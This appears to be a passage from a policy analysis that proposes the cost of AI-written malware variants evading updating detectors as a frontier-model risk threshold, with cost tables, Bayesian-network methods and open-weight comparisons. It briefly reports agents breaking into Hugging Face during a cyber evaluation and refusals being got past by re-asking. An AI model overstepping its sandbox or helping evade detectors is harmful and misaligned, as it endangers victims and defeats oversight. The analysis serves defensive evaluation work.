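Suppose a working variant costs c and a share e of working variants evade the detector. The attacker needs 1/e variants on average to get one through, so the average cost of evasion is c/e. This cost is $1.46 if we use the published estimate of $0.73 for a short data-stealing program and assume that half of working variants evade the detector.

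The defender then writes an update that catches a share g of the variants that would otherwise have got through. The evasion rate falls to e(1 − g), and after k such updates it is e(1 − g)ᵏ. Therefore

cost per evading variant = c / (e(1 − g)ᵏ).

| Updates so far | Each update catches 10% of the rest | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.46 | $1.46 | $1.46 |
| 1 | $1.62 | $2.92 | $14.60 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $11.68 | $1,460 |
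| 5 | $2.47 | $46.72 | $146,000 |
| 10 | $4.19 | $1,495 | $14.6 billion |

After three updates, the attacker pays $1,460 if each update catches 90% of the remaining variants and about $2 if each catches 10%. The model's fee matters far less than the catch rate. Using the recalculated fee of 51 cents instead of 73 would lower every figure in the table by 30%, whereas a single update that catches half the remaining variants doubles what the attacker pays.

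In the formula, every update catches the same share of the variants that earlier updates missed. Real updates probably overlap, because a second signature often matches variants that the first already caught, so the price would rise more slowly than the table shows. The formula also includes only the price of a failed variant, but a failure may set off an alert that ends the campaign. A variant that evades the detector still has to reach a victim and run as intended, so a successful attack costs more than an evading variant.

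Most of the inputs are uncertain. Researchers have measured c for one short program. Measured values of e range from under 1% to 94%, depending on the model, the product and the test. Nobody has published a direct measurement of g for a deployed product, and the closest experiments give values near both 0 and 1. The table therefore shows how the price would change under different conditions and is not an estimate of what attackers pay today.

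### Faster updates, broader updates and new designs

A defender can also respond by updating faster. If the defender blocks each variant one hour after it appears, and each block catches only that variant, an attacker needs 720 evading variants to stay active for 30 days. At $1.46 each, these cost about $1,050. Halving the delay doubles the cost to about $2,100, which is still little for a month-long campaign.

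The table gives the total cost of a 30-day campaign when updates catch some later variants as well.

| Time between updates | No later variants caught | 1% of the rest | 10% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | $44 | $51 | $297 |
| Four hours | $263 | $738 | $2.3 billion |
| One hour | $1,050 | $201,000 | Beyond any budget |

Even very slight generalisation makes frequent updates much more effective, because each update adds to the effect of all the earlier ones. But the largest figures shouldn't be taken literally, because they hold only if hundreds of updates never overlap and the attacker keeps using the same program even as its variants become prohibitively expensive.

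A sensible attacker would start again with a new design, perhaps by describing the program differently or switching to another model. Suppose a fresh start costs $1,000, mostly in labour, and returns the price of a variant to $1.46. If each update catches 90% of the remaining variants, the attacker pays least by abandoning each design after three variants, at an average of $387 per variant. If each update catches 10%, the attacker keeps each design for about 33 variants and pays an average of $43 per variant.

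Broad updates still make the campaign nine times as expensive, but the gap is much smaller than in the first table. The price of a new design limits how much updates can achieve, so a test of variant cost should include it. Language models may also reduce this part of the cost most, since they are good at writing a program again from a description.

### Why a count of variants misleads

The simplest trigger would be the number of working variants a model can produce for a fixed budget. This would be easy to measure, but it could rank models in the wrong order because it ignores how many variants later detector updates catch. Suppose one model writes 10,000 variants for $100, and each detector update catches 99% of those that remain. Another writes 100 for the same money, and each update catches 10%. If half of each model's variants evade the detector at first, the first model looks 100 times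 more dangerous by this measure. After three updates, a variant that still evades the detector costs $20,000 from the first model and $2.74 from the second.

The cost of evading a detector that keeps updating is therefore a better trigger. To measure it, a tester would choose several harmful programs, have the model write variants of each, and discard any that don't work. The tester would run the rest against a detector and give the ones that got through to a team of defenders. The team would update the detector, the model would write new variants, and the process would repeat for a fixed number of rounds. The tester would record all spending, including the cost of broken variants and human help.

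The defenders would also need a limit on false alarms. Without one, they could catch every variant by blocking every unfamiliar program. They should see only as many samples as a real company would receive, because a signature written from 100 variants is usually broader than one written from two.

A threshold might then require extra safeguards for a model if, after five updates, an evading variant of any of the test programs costs less than $100 and less than a tenth of what it would cost with the best existing tool. Testing the $100 limit could take only about $300 worth of variants. If a tester pays for about 410 variants at 73 cents each and none evades detection, the true evasion rate is probably below 0.73%, with 95% confidence, which puts the price of an evading variant above $100. The variants must be independent for this to hold, so 410 near-copies would be much weaker evidence.

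Developers have used cost in thresholds before. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2026) describes several examples. The AI developer Magic set its limit at a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker pays to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. Meta's detailed scenarios refer to attacks that cost significantly less than the same service on the black market. OpenAI suggested in an early version of its framework that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed that measure, and Jackson and colleagues do not know why.

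Rodriguez and colleagues also proposed combining cost measurements into a "cost differential score" for each model. These precedents suggest that writing a cost into a threshold is easier than measuring that cost when defenders respond.

### What the price has to be compared with

The $100 in the example is arbitrary. A better figure would depend on what attackers stand to gain. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) provides a simple rule from a mathematical model of competing attackers and defenders. If an attack costs cₐ, earns bₐ when it succeeds, and has a probability p of being blocked, it pays only when

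bₐ(1 − p) > cₐ.

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives an equivalent rule, that an attack is profitable only if the cost per success is less than the gain. If an evading variant always led to a theft worth $100, an attacker who initially spent $1.46 per evading variant would lose money after two updates that each caught 90% of the remaining variants. If each update caught 50%, it would take seven updates, and if each caught 10%, 41.

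For large ransoms, the same defence would have to hold out much longer. *Ransomware 3.0* cites average payouts above $2 million by 2025. Most variants that evade a detector never earn a ransom, but if one in 1,000 did, each evading variant would still be worth about $2,000 to the attacker on average. No realistic price for a variant would deter a gang that expected to succeed that often against rich targets.

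The price matters more for small victims. Raz and colleagues argue that automation could make it profitable to attack people and businesses that gangs used to ignore because the work cost more than the ransom. At a threshold of $100, a model could therefore greatly increase the number of targets worth attacking, while at $10,000 it would mainly help attackers who already had valuable targets.

Attackers will also spend more on evasion where it gains them more. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), an economic model of an attacker and a defender who both invest in AI, assumes that attacker AI erodes the protection that defender AI provides. The attacker gains more when there is more protection to erode, although each extra unit of attacker AI erodes less than the one before. If this is right, a test against a weak detector could underestimate a model's value to attackers, because existing tools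 would also get past the detector. The best detector for a threshold test is one that stops most existing tools.

### Thresholds as probabilities

With so many uncertain inputs, a single price could seem more precise than it is. Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show how each uncertain quantity, or node, affects the probability of others. The evasion rate, for example, might depend on the model's skill and the quality of the detector. When new evidence changes the probabilities at one node, the network recalculates the others.

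A model crosses Jackson and colleagues' sample threshold if its knowledge, use of tools and ease of access change attackers' methods so much that defences can't keep up, or cause a rapid or dramatic change in the threats people face. They measure whether defences keep up by how easily defenders can limit an attack and recover from it. They admit that the wording is still vague, and use the network to break it into parts that researchers can measure.

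They illustrate the method with phishing. One node represents how well AI writes convincing messages, and another represents how well technical filters stop them. Together with other nodes, these determine the probability that an employee opens a malicious email. The example shows how such a network would fit together but does not estimate the risk from any model.

The same method suits variants well. Suppose experts think that an update catches half of the remaining variants, and their opinion deserves as much weight as ten observations. A test then finds that an update catches 90 of 100 new variants. The combined estimate is

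g = (5 + 90) / (10 + 100) ≈ 86%.

Putting this into the formula raises the price of an evading variant after three updates from about $12 to about $576. The experts' opinion would have mattered much more if the test had covered only five variants.

A network can also represent the chance that an estimate is badly wrong. Suppose a tester thinks g is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, then sees an update catch two of three unseen variants. This result is nine times as likely if g is 90%, so the probability of that value rises to 90%. After three updates, there is still a 10% chance that the price is only $2, even though the weighted average of the two possible prices is about $1,314, well above a limit of $100. A threshold should therefore state both the limit and the acceptable probability of crossing it.

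Jackson and colleagues list further uses for a network. Users can work backwards from a harmful outcome to its likely causes, vary one input at a time to see which matters most, or try combinations of future developments. For attack variants, varying one input at a time would quickly show that g deserves more research than the model's price.

The method has serious limitations, most of which the Berkeley researchers acknowledge. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, experts disagree, and security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports to sell their products. Nobody has a record of models crossing an "intolerable" threshold to check the network's predictions against. Someone also has to revise the network's structure as attackers change their methods, because updating the numbers doesn't make up for missing nodes. The researchers say that deciding what probability of harm is intolerable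 is a societal question, not a statistical one.

### Nine models of AI-enabled attack

The most detailed attempt to put numbers into such networks is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine types of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimated

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

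The researchers calculated an attack's chance of success from its steps, all of which had to succeed. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks in two public benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine human experts answered for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds.

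The estimates suggested that the AI of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. One of the two exceptions was state espionage with polymorphic malware, where small decreases in several factors added up to a large fall in expected harm. This result is only weak evidence against the idea that easily produced variants matter. The simulated experts thought AI tools might slow down or mislead such skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages for technical reasons.

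Murray and colleagues also found that the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause of a change in risk. They credited each factor according to the logarithm of its change, so a factor that doubled received half as much credit as one that quadrupled. The simulated experts reasoned that attackers who made more attempts would need more infrastructure and run a greater risk of arrest. A language model that writes variants with little effort removes neither obstacle, which is a reasonable argument against assuming that attacks will multiply as fast as variants.

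However, the simulated experts were least reliable when estimating quantities, such as the number of attempts. In the scenario that humans also assessed, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed widely about quantities. The finding that attempts matter less may therefore partly reflect how Claude estimates them.

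The models also leave out the defenders' response. Suppose 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If easily produced variants double the number of attempts, the expected harm rises to $100 million. But if the extra samples help defenders write updates that halve the success rate, it returns to $50 million. The researchers left out this response because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, but they said others could add it.

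In some scenarios they also treated evasion as certain to succeed, since the probabilities for other steps already included its effect. This avoids counting the same obstacle twice but makes it impossible to see the effect of a change in evasion. Giving evasion its own node, with a success rate that falls after each update, would connect the variant calculation to estimates of harm. Murray and colleagues advise against using their current numbers to make decisions, and for now a node for g would rest on even less evidence.

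### Older tools were already cheap

A language model may add very little to an attacker's ability to produce a first variant, because mutation engines and malware toolkits made variants almost free long before language models existed. But the model's variants may survive detector updates better. Suppose an older engine's working variants cost a tenth of a cent each, and each update catches 99% of the variants that still evade the detector. A language model's variants cost 73 cents each, but each update catches only half of those still evading it. The table assumes that half of each tool's variants evade the detector at first.

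| Updates so far | Older engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.002 | $1.46 |
| 1 | $0.20 | $2.92 |
| 2 | $20 | $5.84 |
| 3 | $2,000 | $11.68 |

The older engine is far cheaper at first, but the model becomes cheaper after the second update and costs about 170 times less after the third. Whether real tools differ this much is unknown. In the small comparison in *LLMalMorph*, an older tool did nearly as well as a language model, but no defender updated a detector between rounds.

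Developers should test the older tools in the same way and count only the difference as uplift. If the difference is small, the model won't cross the threshold, and the developer will have no reason to restrict it on these grounds. The comparison should be with tools that don't use AI. Jackson and colleagues warn that if developers compare each model only with earlier models, a series of small increases can make a large total risk seem normal.

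### New vulnerabilities may matter more

A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software can give attackers access that they would not get from any number of disguised invoices. Nearly every member of the Frontier Model Forum already singles out this ability in its thresholds. A developer with limited testing staff could reasonably test for it first.

Variant cost should therefore be an additional test, not a replacement. Jackson and colleagues argue that current thresholds focus too much on rare, spectacular attacks and may miss gradual changes in common ones. A variant threshold could also lead to milder safeguards than a zero-day threshold. For example, a developer might monitor accounts that repeatedly ask for new versions of the same suspicious program, without restricting the model for everyone else.

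The two abilities also reinforce each other. Suppose an attacker can use a zero-day exploit to break into 50 companies a day, and the software's makers take ten days to fix the flaw. If defenders learn to recognise the attacker's malware after one day, the attacker gets about 50 victims. If the attacker can keep producing variants that evade detection, the total could reach 500. A developer that tested only a model's ability to produce the exploit would miss most of this increase.

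### The test could teach evasion

Repeatedly asking a model to evade detectors produces examples that would help train a model to evade them better. The danger is greatest if a developer includes the results in a later model's training data or rewards a model for evading detection. A model that sees which variants failed can also adapt within the same session, even though testing alone does not change its parameters.

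Testers can reduce the danger by keeping prompts, variants and results out of all training data and by publishing the costs but not the code. Keeping the tests private would help too, as it does for other cyber evaluations. The tests also need strict isolation, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation.

Hiding the detector's results from the model would be safer still but less realistic, because attackers can test attacks against products they have bought. A compromise would be to run most rounds without feedback and a few with it, in a more secure environment. Defenders could also use the variants to improve their detectors before attackers produced similar ones.

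### Open-weight models are four to seven months behind

A threshold may lead a company to restrict its own model, but an attacker can download an open-weight one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. In tests through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

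We can't tell from these results when open-weight models will match the large advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI also considers the comparison on simulated networks weaker because it covered fewer tests. AISI made no special effort to get the best results from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

Safeguards offer little protection once a model's parameters are public. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking a few more times. On tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. If variants became cheaper by the same factor, the 720 variants in the earlier example would cost about $24 instead of $1,050. Defenders could cancel out that saving with two more updates if each caught 90% of the remaining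 variants, but they would need about 36 if each caught only 10%.

A delay of four to seven months is useful if defenders prepare during it. If they used a restricted model to write variants and updated their detectors once a week, they could make about 17 updates in four months or 30 in seven. Even if each update caught only 10% of the remaining variants, the starting price of $1.46 would rise to about $9 or $34 before the open-weight model arrived. This assumes that updates based on one model's variants work equally well against another's, which nobody has tested.

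Open-weight models may already have caught up with closed models at producing variants. AISI tested difficult cyber tasks, whereas the lightweight DeepSeek model in Yuan and Dong's test got past commercial products in nearly every run. If an open-weight model can already produce variants below the threshold price, restricting a closed model will not prevent attackers from obtaining them. Developers of open-weight models would therefore need to test for this before release, because they cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded.
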